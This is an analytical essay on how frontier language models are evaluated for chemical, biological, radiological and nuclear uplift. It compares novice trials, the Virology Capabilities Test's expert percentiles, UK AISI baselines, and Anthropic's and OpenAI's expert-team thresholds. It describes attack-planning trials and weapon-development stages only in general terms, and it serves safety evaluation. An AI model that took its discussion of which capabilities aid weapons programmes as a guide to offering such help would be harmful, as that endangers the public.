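The list comes from Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. They argue that uplift trials are hard to compare because each defines a non-expert, a threat and a meaningful result differently. Their framework requires researchers to settle all three before the trial begins. They then applied it to an unreleased model, with 527 participants who wrote plans for chemical, biological,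 radiological or nuclear attacks. (A radiological weapon harms people with radioactive material, without a nuclear explosion.)

The framework sets minimum and maximum levels of education for participants. For the biological plans, for example, participants needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology but could not have completed a biology degree. These limits exclude people who could not act on a model's advice and people who might manage without it. The rules for chemical and radiological plans were similar. The nuclear plans had no minimum, because that scenario concerned obtaining and smuggling material, which ordinary courses don't teach.

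The researchers gave everyone in the same field the same weapon, target and budget. Chemical, biological and radiological scenarios involved attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties or expose at least 100 people. Plans had to cover every step from obtaining resources to carrying out the attack.

The study distinguishes two forms of uplift. Generative uplift is the help a model gives in making a plan from scratch. The researchers measured it by comparing people who had the model from the start with people who had only a search engine. Revisionist uplift is the help a model gives in improving an existing plan. The researchers measured it by having one group plan without the model on the first day and revise with it on the second. No group revised without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from having four more hours to work.

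Specialists scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Uplift counted as material only if the improvement on at least one measure was statistically significant, after correcting for the number of measures tested, and was at least 10 percent of the scale. Both conditions had to hold for planning from scratch and for revising. Requiring uplift in both tasks protects against a false alarm from the uncontrolled second day, but it could miss a real danger, because an attacker needs only one of the two kinds of help. In at least one field, the effects on the two tasks were statistically significant but in opposite directions.

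The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological plans, where it was clearest in plans made from scratch. In their comparison with earlier trials, they describe this result as slightly above the threshold. Yet specialists rated the instruction in many assisted plans as equal to an expert's or better in all four fields:

| Field | Assisted plans with expert-equivalent instruction | Material uplift |
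|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

The model's instruction received almost identical quality ratings in the chemical and radiological fields, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift over plans made with a search engine. Expert-quality instruction adds little if public sources are already good enough, or if the user cannot turn it into a better plan. A developer that relied on the ratings alone would have concluded that the model crossed the threshold in every field, because the study required expert-level instruction in only 10 percent of cases.

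Gupta and colleagues also required the plans to be reliable enough, and they set the bar for each type of weapon at the share of past plots that led to the actual use of an agent. In the database they used, that share was 55 percent for chemical plots and 7 percent for radiological plots. The specialists estimated the same chance at 11 percent for the assisted chemical plans and 23 percent for the radiological ones, so only the radiological plans passed. Both would have passed a common bar of 7 percent and failed one of 55 percent. It seems odd to set a lower bar for a weapon because past plotters found it harder to use, though one could defend this by arguing that even modest reliability would be new for such a weapon.

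After the trial, the developers trained the model to resist the relevant requests and updated their content filters. When they repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody attempted to carry out any of the plans in the study, so the estimates of success remain expert guesses.

### How participants affect the result

The trials define novices differently, so someone who qualifies for one may not qualify for another. A biology graduate fits Anthropic's description of people with basic technical backgrounds but has too much education for the Amazon study. The same graduate could join the laboratory trial if they had very little laboratory experience. A history student with no science courses could also join the laboratory trial but would not meet the Amazon study's minimum requirement for its biological plans. Anthropic calls the participants in its Opus 4 trial novices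 but does not give eligibility criteria in its description of the trial.

Gupta and colleagues say that including people above the ceiling would inflate the measured effect, because they already have the necessary knowledge. That shouldn't happen in a randomised trial, since both groups would include such people, whose knowledge would raise both scores. The better reason for a ceiling is that results for experts don't show whether AI helps novices.

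A mixed group can also hide an effect. Suppose a model doubles the success rate of biology students from 10 to 20 percent and does nothing for history students, who always fail. A trial of biology students alone would find a gain of ten percentage points. A trial with equal numbers of both would find a gain of five, from 5 to 10 percent, and might be too small to distinguish that gain from chance. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience of biology changed how much AI helped, but they could test this only for the task of growing cells.

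Anthropic's 2026 trials, by contrast, used participants who were far from novices by the standard of the novice threshold. The virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic lists as evidence about known biological weapons, used biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons expertise. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic describes a "non-expert PhD exercise" on chemical weapons, in which people with the model did significantly better than a control group with only the internet.

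A poor result in trials with such participants can still provide evidence about novices. If biologists with doctorates cannot write a complete protocol with a model's help, someone with a bachelor's degree probably can't either. But success would prove little about novices, because the specialists might have supplied what the model lacked. Anthropic reports that the level of Mythos 5's scientific work matched its user's expertise, so people who knew more got more out of it.

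That seems to conflict with several experts' conclusion that Mythos Preview helps most where the user knows least. Both can be true if novices gain more from the model than experts do but still end up with worse results. Novices' results would then matter more for a threshold based on the gain, and experts' results would matter more for one based on the final result. But one of the experts suggested that people may overrate the model outside their own field because they can't recognise its mistakes there.

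### The same results under different rules

| | Participants | Comparison | What they produced | Grading | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Contractors described as novices | Basic internet resources | A written plan | Rubric with partial credit | Ratio up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant risk |
| Hong and colleagues | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | Internet with AI blocked | Laboratory work | Measurements of samples, by staff who did not know the group | Statistically significant rise in completion of the core tasks |
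| Gupta and colleagues | Some coursework but no degree in the field (nuclear had no floor) | Search engine | A written plan | Specialists who did not know the group | Statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale, in both forms of uplift |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Biologists with doctoral-level training | Internet only | A written protocol | Rubric with 18 fatal errors | Notable if the assisted group averages fewer than 1.8 fatal errors |

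The current policy doesn't give a baseline for its novice threshold, but Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 does, namely what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. The control group, however, used the internet as it was at the time of the trial. Any improvement in public resources since 2023 would have raised the control score and lowered the ratio, which was already close to the threshold in the Opus 4 trial.

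The way a trial is graded can change its conclusion. Hong and colleagues found no benefit from AI when they counted people who completed the core tasks, but a fairly consistent one when they counted completed steps. The result for steps is a reason to worry if a determined attacker would eventually get through the remaining ones, but the result for completed tasks deserves more weight if the last steps are where amateurs fail.

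The trials differ most in their decision rules. In the Opus 4 trial, Sonnet 4 raised the average score by 17 percentage points, from 25 to 42 percent. That is well above Gupta and colleagues' size requirement of 10 percent of the scale, but Anthropic expressed the same result as a ratio of 1.70 and judged that it fell short of the novice threshold. With so few participants, the gain might not have passed the Amazon study's other tests.

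A ratio is an especially poor measure of uplift when the control group does well. In the laboratory trial, 55.3 percent of people grew cells successfully without AI, so even a model that helped everyone succeed would have had a ratio of only 1.8. Under Anthropic's rule for the planning trial, such a model would still count as an acceptable risk. The actual gain of 13.5 percentage points was large enough for the Amazon rule but narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gain was 17 points and statistically significant, without a correction for testing several tasks. An evaluator could report the result for growing cells as uplift or as no uplift, depending on whether they count people who dropped out as failures.

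Small groups add more uncertainty. In Anthropic's virology trials, the group with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 fatal errors, while an earlier group with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model may not have been worse, since each group had only ten people and the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The average with Mythos Preview was 4.3, lower than both but well above the 1.8 that Anthropic would have considered notable. Anthropic kept its safeguards for the novice threshold on Mythos Preview anyway.

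## The Virology Capabilities Test and expert percentiles

Trials with people are slow, so developers also rely on written tests, which they can repeat for every new model. In the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the test-taker reads about laboratory experiments with viruses and has to say what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, an organisation that works on pandemic prevention, released it in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety and other researchers. The VCT is one of the three most common public tests of biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

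The test is best known for the claim that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. This comparison doesn't show whether a model helps people, which is what the novice threshold depends on.

### Writing and filtering the questions

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. Other experts reviewed and edited every question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the remaining 322 questions, 221 included an image, such as a photograph of a result, and 101 were text only.

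The questions cover methods that could be misused and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

The web-search filter may have given models a slight advantage in the comparison. It removed questions that a person with a search engine could answer, but SecureBio does not describe removing questions that a language model could answer.

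Scores on the test look low because the marking is strict. In the version used to compare models with experts, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

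Strict marking also magnifies differences in accuracy. Suppose every question had six statements and a person's judgements of them were independent. Someone who judged 78 percent of the statements correctly would get 0.78⁶, or about 23 percent, of the questions right. Someone who judged 87 percent correctly would get about 43 percent right, nearly double the score.

### The 94 percent claim

SecureBio set the expert baseline by giving virologists questions matched to the areas in which they said they were most competent. The virologists averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test, and outperformed 94 percent of the virologists when SecureBio compared them on the questions each virologist was given. On the same comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the 81st percentile and an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 75th. Gemini 1.5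 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist.

SecureBio reports how many virologists wrote questions but not how many took the test. If each percentage is a simple share of the same group, rounded to a whole number, the smallest group of test-takers that could produce 94, 81 and 75 percent is 16 people. Groups of 32 or 36 would also fit, as would some larger ones. In a group of 16, o3 would have beaten 15 people, and one more person outscoring it would have lowered its figure from 94 to 88 percent. In a group of 36, o3 would have beaten 34, and each person would count for about three percentage points.

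The claim lost some of its detail as it spread. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025) refers to "PhD-level virologists", although SecureBio required only one year of graduate research from its question writers. Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* takes the results to suggest that AI has surpassed human experts in practical virology knowledge, a much broader claim than that it outscored them on a set of questions.

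### What a percentile can show

The virologists answered different questions, so the 94 percent is the share of them that o3 outscored on their own question sets. It does not rank everyone on the same exam, as a percentile suggests. A virologist with an unusually hard set of questions could score lower than o3 while knowing more than a colleague who outscored it.

A percentile also doesn't reflect the margin by which a model beats each expert, because a one-question lead counts as much as a ten-question lead. It doesn't measure the model's overall accuracy either. The best models now outperform every expert but still get nearly half the questions wrong.

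Each expert's score is also uncertain, because it rests on a limited number of questions. Suppose an expert answers 20 questions and scores about 22 percent. The standard error, which is the typical size of the gap between a measured score and the one that an endless supply of similar questions would give, is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.093, or about 9 percentage points

Two standard errors on either side give a range of about 4 to 40 percent, which includes people who know almost nothing about the subject and people who would nearly match o3.

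The order of experts who rank close together is therefore unreliable. For example, if two virologists would average 17 and 27 percent over many questions but each answers only 20, the weaker one has about a one in six chance of scoring higher and about a one in nine chance of a tie.

For a model well above the average, luck in the experts' scores is more likely to lower the percentile than to raise it, so it isn't a reason to think 94 percent is too high. Luck spreads the experts' scores more widely than their abilities, and a few ordinary experts will outscore a strong model by chance. Even if every expert had a true rate of 22 percent, about 2 percent of them would get nine or more questions out of 20 right and so beat o3's score. The data are enough to conclude that o3 did better than most of these virologists on this kind of question, but probably not to distinguish the 94th percentile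 from, say, the 88th.

A percentile can become meaningless when experts answer very few questions. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on another of its tests, World-Class Biology, and placed it in the 100th percentile, even though one expert who answered only two questions had outscored it.

### The expert as a baseline

The virologists also worked under different conditions from ordinary research. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

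It matters a good deal that the experts could not consult colleagues. A virologist writing for SecureBio recalls that doctoral students who were stuck would show their results to several people, each of whom had spent years on variations of one technique. The answer key similarly reflects what a few virologists agreed on after review. SecureBio concludes that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying their field's consensus, and that models were surprisingly good at it because they had learned from the writing of many specialists. If so, the test compares one person with something like the pooled opinion of a profession.

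That comparison is reasonable for some threat models, because a lone attacker has no colleagues to ask, but it is a poor basis for saying that models understand virology better than a working laboratory does.

SecureBio matched questions to each expert's specialty because a virologist cannot be expected to know every method in virology, and someone who has spent ten years on one virus family may be close to a novice with another. Matching can change whether an expert or a model ranks higher. Suppose virology has five areas, and an expert would score 30 percent in her own and 8 percent in each of the others, while a model would score 25 percent in every area. The expert scores higher than the model on matched questions, but on an exam that covers all five areas equally, she averages 12.4 percent, about half the model's score.

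"Expert level" therefore has at least two meanings here, and SecureBio chose the one that favours the humans. Breadth may matter more to an attacker, though, because a project that involves several techniques might need advice from several specialists. One model could replace them all, even if it never beat the best person in any single area. The virologists in the baseline are also much more ordinary than the rare specialists in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

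### Scores since 2025

The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent on the VCT, higher than every expert who had taken it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, scored about 54 percent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Once a model has beaten everyone in the baseline, its percentile cannot rise further, so only the raw score can show later progress.

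In July 2026, SecureBio issued a revised test with 279 questions, 107 of them text only. It had noticed earlier that models consistently disagreed with the answer key on a few questions, and it acknowledged that progress is hard to measure where expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick". Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the revised text-only questions for 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Experts averaged 21.1 percent on these questions, while the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 percent and Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52 percent.

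SecureBio has three related tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with viruses that could be misused. World-Class Biology requires written answers that only a handful of specialists would know.

| Test | Expert reference | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best open-weight model in Reflection AI's comparison |
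|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22.1% | 52.0% | about 54% | 56.4% (revised, text only) |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 56.2% | about 60% | 59.3% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 64.7% | | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 53.2% | about 68% | 47.9% |

The reference score for the virology test is the experts' average. SecureBio's reference scores for the other three tests are slightly above the typical expert score. Test versions and settings differ, so small gaps between models mean little. But on three of the four tests, models that anyone can download score about as well as recent closed ones. If these scores did measure danger, restricting the closed models would do little to reduce it.

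### The UK AI Security Institute's comparisons

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, makes similar comparisons without percentiles. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models released up to October 2025 with human experts on two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Experts averaged 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. The best models exceeded the biology baseline by up to 60 percent, which implies a score of about 61 percent.

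On the institute's biology troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 44 percent and the best models scored almost 90 percent higher in relative terms. That implies a score a little above 80 percent, a lead of nearly 40 percentage points. By the same relative measure, o3 scored about 98 percent higher than the virologists on the VCT, although its lead there was 22 percentage points.

The institute's experts had doctorates in relevant subjects or were "equivalent professionals", such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy. A policy professional may know a great deal about dangerous pathogens but never have grown a virus. This lack of laboratory experience matters little for questions about general biology, but it could make the baseline too easy to beat on questions about failed experiments. Separate tests use images of problems a novice would meet in a laboratory, such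 as contamination or an unclear instrument reading. Expert baselines on three of these tasks ranged from 42 to 64 percent. Models first outscored the experts on these tests in mid-2025.

### From a test score to real danger

SecureBio argues that the VCT matters because virologists learn much of what they need to know from conversation, and this knowledge is hard to find in print. An amateur without experienced colleagues will therefore get stuck. If a model can give the advice those colleagues would have given, more people can get past the points where they would otherwise fail. SecureBio adds that the test does not measure hazard as such, because its methods are standard ones that researchers use every day. It still recommends that public models withhold expert guidance on the methods most likely to help someone cause mass harm.

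One objection is that a person must already know a lot to ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems that come next.

Zhang and colleagues found some support for that reply. People without science degrees scored 5.1 percent on VCT questions with the internet alone and 27.7 percent with language models, while the experts scored 22.2 percent. But the novices had up to an hour and a half per question, at least three times as long as the experts. Even with access to o3, they also scored well below the 43.8 percent that o3 scored by itself on the full test.

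These results also don't show whether a beginner could give a model the information it needs. In each question, a virologist has already chosen the relevant facts and described them in the right terms. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, and may report the wrong detail to the model or none at all. The images in the VCT reduce this problem but don't remove it, since someone still had to decide what to photograph.

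The other main objection is that a written test cannot measure manual skill. SecureBio answers that it designed the questions to capture tacit knowledge, drawing them from real laboratory work and excluding any that a web search could solve. This addresses the tacit knowledge that an experienced person can put into words, but not the part that consists of practised movements. SecureBio itself said that studies in real laboratories would have to show whether AI improves results. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe SecureBio's later work as an effort to move beyond asking whether a model knows biology.

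Evidence from laboratories is still mixed. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the support that doctoral researchers give in a laboratory. It also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link. The institute's finding doesn't show that heavier use caused the success, because more diligent people may both use a model more and succeed more often.

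High scores on knowledge tests don't even guarantee success at other work on a computer. Among the 13 models that Reflection AI compared, Beam came first on the human pathogen test and tied for third on the VCT. On two tasks in which models had to use software to design DNA sequences, it came eleventh. The drop is large, although the exact rank is uncertain because each task had only ten cases.

Reflection AI also gave 20 people without scientific training either Beam or Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and asked them to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Both models score above 50 percent on the revised VCT questions, more than twice the expert average, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero on their plans. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 percent of the Kimi K3 group's combined total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material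 help. The trial had no group without a model, so it could not measure uplift directly, and its participants had less training than the novices in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds.

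## The expert-team threshold for novel weapons

A novice with a model's help would mostly try to copy a weapon that already exists. Designing a new one takes trained people, often several with different specialties. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate threshold for models that would help such people. Anthropic's is CB-2, and OpenAI's is the Critical level for biology and chemistry.

Anthropic added its threshold in March 2025 and has reworded it twice since. The second rewording came in May 2026, shortly before the company released Claude Mythos 5, which probably meets the threshold under either the old wording or the new one, but not both.

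### Three wordings

In March 2025, Anthropic described a threshold for a model that could "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs", where CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Its examples of such uplift were designing new weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes, and greatly lowering technical barriers. A more specific definition in an appendix required the model to raise a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" to roughly the level of a "world-class, state-backed bioweapons team".

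These two definitions don't quite match. A state programme that already has experts could gain a great deal from working faster, which would meet the main text's definition. But the appendix requires the model to raise a fairly junior team almost to the level of the best teams.

In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. The new threshold no longer mentioned states, left out nuclear and radiological weapons, and added a minimum level of harm, "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Its title referred to novel weapons, but its definition did not require the weapon to be new.

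Version 3.3, from May 2026, changed the test from whether a model can help to whether it can substitute for the expertise whose scarcity now prevents most groups from developing new weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, this means that a well-resourced team that would otherwise have had to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists" could instead use the model for the whole process, from designing an agent to releasing it.

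| | March 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | "Moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams | "Threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "A well-resourced team" that lacks a world-leading specialist |
| What the model does | "Substantially uplift" their capabilities | "Significantly help" them | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise |
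| Which weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical, biological | New chemical or biological |
| How much harm | Not stated | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |

The consequences of crossing the threshold also changed, but only once, in version 3.0 (February 2026). In 2025 Anthropic expected that crossing it would require ASL-4, a new level of safeguards that included security against theft by states. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has planned to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It now presents security against theft by states as a recommendation for the whole industry.

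### What the footnotes add

The May wording has four footnotes, which exclude many cases that the main sentence alone might include. Anthropic kept them in version 3.4 in July.

One footnote limits the threshold to weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. An attack that killed 10,000 people would be the deadliest terrorist attack in history but would fall far below that level. The requirement also excludes nearly all chemical weapons, even though the threshold names them, because chemical agents don't spread from person to person and are very unlikely to cause harm on that scale.

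The CB-2 threshold also describes the team. Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities, and says it is interested in teams that real threat actors could realistically assemble. A model that is no use to a lone graduate can therefore still cross the threshold. Much faster work alone does not count if a state programme already employs the specialists it needs, because the model isn't substituting for them. The 2025 wording did count faster work, for moderately resourced state programmes with their own expert teams. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and adds that advanced models could accelerate them.

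The specialists number "hundreds", according to a third footnote. By comparison, about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus, according to the congressional testimony that Karnofsky quotes. The rarer the expert, the more a model has to offer to replace them. Anthropic doesn't specify whether it means hundreds of specialists in total or in each field. The footnote also doesn't specify how many specialists the model must replace, though a weapon might need one to design the agent and another to work out how to release it.

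The last footnote sets the baseline at the best AI models of 2023. Help those models could already give doesn't count, so the threshold is somewhat harder to cross than it would be if the baseline were no AI at all.

### Clarification or revision

In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic called the May change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It argued that its earlier reasons for judging that models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

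That argument establishes only that a model below the old threshold is also below the new one. For the two wordings to mean the same thing, any model below the new threshold would also have to be below the old one. Raising a high-jump bar from 1.8 to 2 metres changes the standard rather than clarifying it, even though a jumper who cannot clear 1.8 metres cannot clear 2 metres either.

To see how this can fail, suppose a weapon takes four stages and a team has a 40 percent chance of completing each one. A specialist in any stage would raise the chance for that stage to 80 percent. A model does the same for three stages but doesn't help with the fourth.

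| | Calculation | Chance of completing the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Team alone | 0.4⁴ | 2.6% |
| Team with the model | 0.8³ × 0.4 | 20% |
| Team with the model and a specialist in the fourth stage | 0.8⁴ | 41% |

The model makes the team eight times as likely to succeed, which is significant help by any ordinary standard. But the team lacks a specialist for one stage, so the model arguably does not substitute for the scarce expertise across the whole process. If the weapon were destructive enough, the model would cross the February threshold but probably not the May one.

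The blogger thezvi makes a similar objection in *Claude Opus 4.8*. He argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, because help other than substituting for elite specialists no longer counts. He also argues that the new wording implies a shortage of those specialists is the only obstacle that matters. If a team lacks time, money or the capacity to run enough experiments, a model that eased those constraints would make an attack more likely without replacing anyone.

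The May threshold is harder to cross than the February one because the model must substitute for a specialist rather than only help, but Anthropic also lowered the required harm. A model that let a team create something about as bad as COVID-19 without a specialist would cross the May threshold but not the February one, which required damage far beyond that. The lower harm requirement probably matters less in practice than the move from help to substitution, since nobody could predict the death toll of a new agent precisely enough to tell the two levels of harm apart.

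*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also calls the change a revision that raised the threshold, and questions whether Anthropic should have skipped new trials with people for Opus 4.8. The company relied on its finding that an older but more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, had not crossed the threshold. But Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two automated tests. Anthropic attributed one result mainly to a grading script that had wrongly penalised Mythos Preview. On the other test, Opus 4.8 was better at ranking a whole set of RNA sequences but worse at ranking the best ones, and Anthropic judged that this did not make it materially more dangerous. If Anthropic did raise the threshold, the criticism about skipped trials is somewhat weaker, because a model that failed to reach the old threshold is even less likely to reach the new one.

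Anthropic's best defence is that its March 2025 appendix already described a team of recent PhDs reaching the level of the world's best, which is closer to the May 2026 wording than to the February wording. The February wording was very broad, because any good research tool helps experts. In May, Anthropic said it was uncertain how much Opus 4.8 might speed up weapons development by people who already had the expertise, and Anthropic repeated this for Claude Sonnet 5. Read literally, the February wording might have applied to both models. So the new text may well be closer to what Anthropic originally meant, but it is still a revision, and Anthropic uses the word "revises" in its list of policy changes.

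### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic offers to the general public, uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards.

The strongest evidence that the model might have crossed this threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctoral-level training each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated the plans would have taken 40 to 95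 working days without AI.

Anthropic says this suggests that the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". The result is consistent with that claim, but six pairs are too few to establish it. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. A moderate specialist advantage would make that outcome less likely, but it could still easily happen. All the pairs had the model, so the exercise also couldn't measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

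A trial that more closely resembled the threat used five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps of planning a catastrophic biological attack. But all five chose the same general class of agent, and reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. Because the teams used the same model, their choices may not have been independent, and five similar plans are weaker evidence of what the model can do than five different ones would be.

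Specialists who probed the model were impressed by its command of the literature and its ability to combine fields. Some credited it with design help that "few people could provide on demand", within the limits of published knowledge. But it tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, its initial assessments were too optimistic, and it recovered poorly when someone pointed out its mistakes. Its protocols stayed superficial until an expert improved them. Chemists had trouble getting it to suggest anything beyond the published literature.

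Anthropic based its decision mainly on its judgement that the model was too poor at open-ended idea generation, and at recovering from critical errors, to replace most kinds of world-class expert. This seems reasonable as a judgement about substitution, because leading specialists are valuable largely for knowing what to try when the literature has no answer or an experiment has failed.

The same evidence shows that the model is useful to experts. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 "can likely accelerate well-resourced expert teams" working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It also thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

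### The same model under the earlier wordings

A model crossed the February threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors" such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and materially raising a team's chances of success sounds like significant help. Mythos 5 could still have fallen below the threshold for two reasons. It might have helped well-resourced teams but not moderately resourced ones, although the footnote's example of a well-resourced team, with a few million dollars and some recent PhDs, sounds fairly moderate. The more serious reason is that the weapons had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Even so, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold.

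Under the March 2025 wording, Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the threshold, because substantially accelerating existing processes was enough. The appendix makes this less certain, because faster work doesn't bring a junior team up to the level of a world-class state programme. But the 2025 policy required Anthropic to show that a model was below the threshold, which would have been hard with a judgement this uncertain. If it couldn't, Anthropic would have needed the ASL-4 safeguards that it had planned but not yet specified.

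Whether a model has crossed CB-2 matters less under the 2026 policy. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 that restrict access to advanced biology research, and it is giving vetted users separate access to the full biological capabilities of Mythos 5. These steps resemble the ones it plans for a model that has crossed CB-2. Anthropic assessed the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low but very uncertain, and higher than for any earlier model.

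In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not reached CB-2 either. In September it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and gave the public version the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having only CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same protections as Opus 5. In an independent review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR highlighted how much Anthropic depends on labor-intensive evaluations. These are hard to repeat for every model, and outsiders can rarely reproduce them.

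### OpenAI's Critical level

According to OpenAI, a model can reach the Critical level in biology in two ways. The first is by enabling an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as one comparable to a new "CDC Class A biological agent". The CDC is the US public health agency, and its top category of biological threats includes smallpox and anthrax. The second is by being able, when connected to laboratory equipment, to complete the engineering or synthesis of a novel biological threat or an existing regulated one without people.

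OpenAI's threshold therefore concerns one expert or none, while Anthropic's concerns a team. OpenAI doesn't define "expert", though its reference to enabling one suggests that the model must make possible something the expert could not otherwise do. The two thresholds can give opposite verdicts on the same model:

| Hypothetical model | CB-2 | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Enables a lone expert to create a new pathogen, but can't help anyone release it effectively | No | Yes |
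| Lets a funded team manage without a top specialist, but is not enough for any one expert | Yes | Probably not |
| Makes a known, regulated pathogen with laboratory robots and no people | No | Yes |

The first model does not meet the CB-2 threshold because Anthropic requires the whole process, including dissemination. The third does not meet it because the pathogen isn't new. The third model could still be very dangerous, since anyone with the equipment could use it, whatever their training. It might cross Anthropic's novice threshold instead.

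It isn't clear whether Mythos 5 would qualify under OpenAI's first route. Helping an expert team work faster and succeed more often might count as enabling, but it might not if the team already had some chance of succeeding. OpenAI describes the danger as "proliferating the ability" to create such agents, which suggests that it is mainly worried about people who couldn't create them before. If so, its concern is similar to Anthropic's current one.

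The OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds differ more in their consequences than in their definitions. OpenAI would halt further development of a model that reached the Critical level, whereas Anthropic has no equivalent automatic halt for CB-2.

### Why teams are hard to test

People in a team divide the work, so a model can beat every member and still do worse than the team. Suppose three scientists each have an independent 30 percent chance of solving a problem, and the team recognises any correct solution they find. The team then succeeds about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³). A model that solves 50 percent of such problems would outscore each scientist but not the team. Expert baselines made up of individual scores, such as the one for the Virology Capabilities Test, can't show whether a model is worse than a team.

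A score for the whole team also may not show whether the model replaced the missing specialist or helped the existing members understand each other's work. CB-2 concerns only the first, although both could make an attack more likely.

Trials with teams also need many more people. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues got 153 results from 153 participants, but would have got only 51 if they had worked in teams of three. Anthropic's attack-planning trial used 15 people and produced five results. Its chemical weapons trial for Mythos 5, in which people worked alone, compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. World-leading specialists are even harder to find. If a field has 300 of them, a trial with 30 in the comparison group would have to recruit one in ten for that group.

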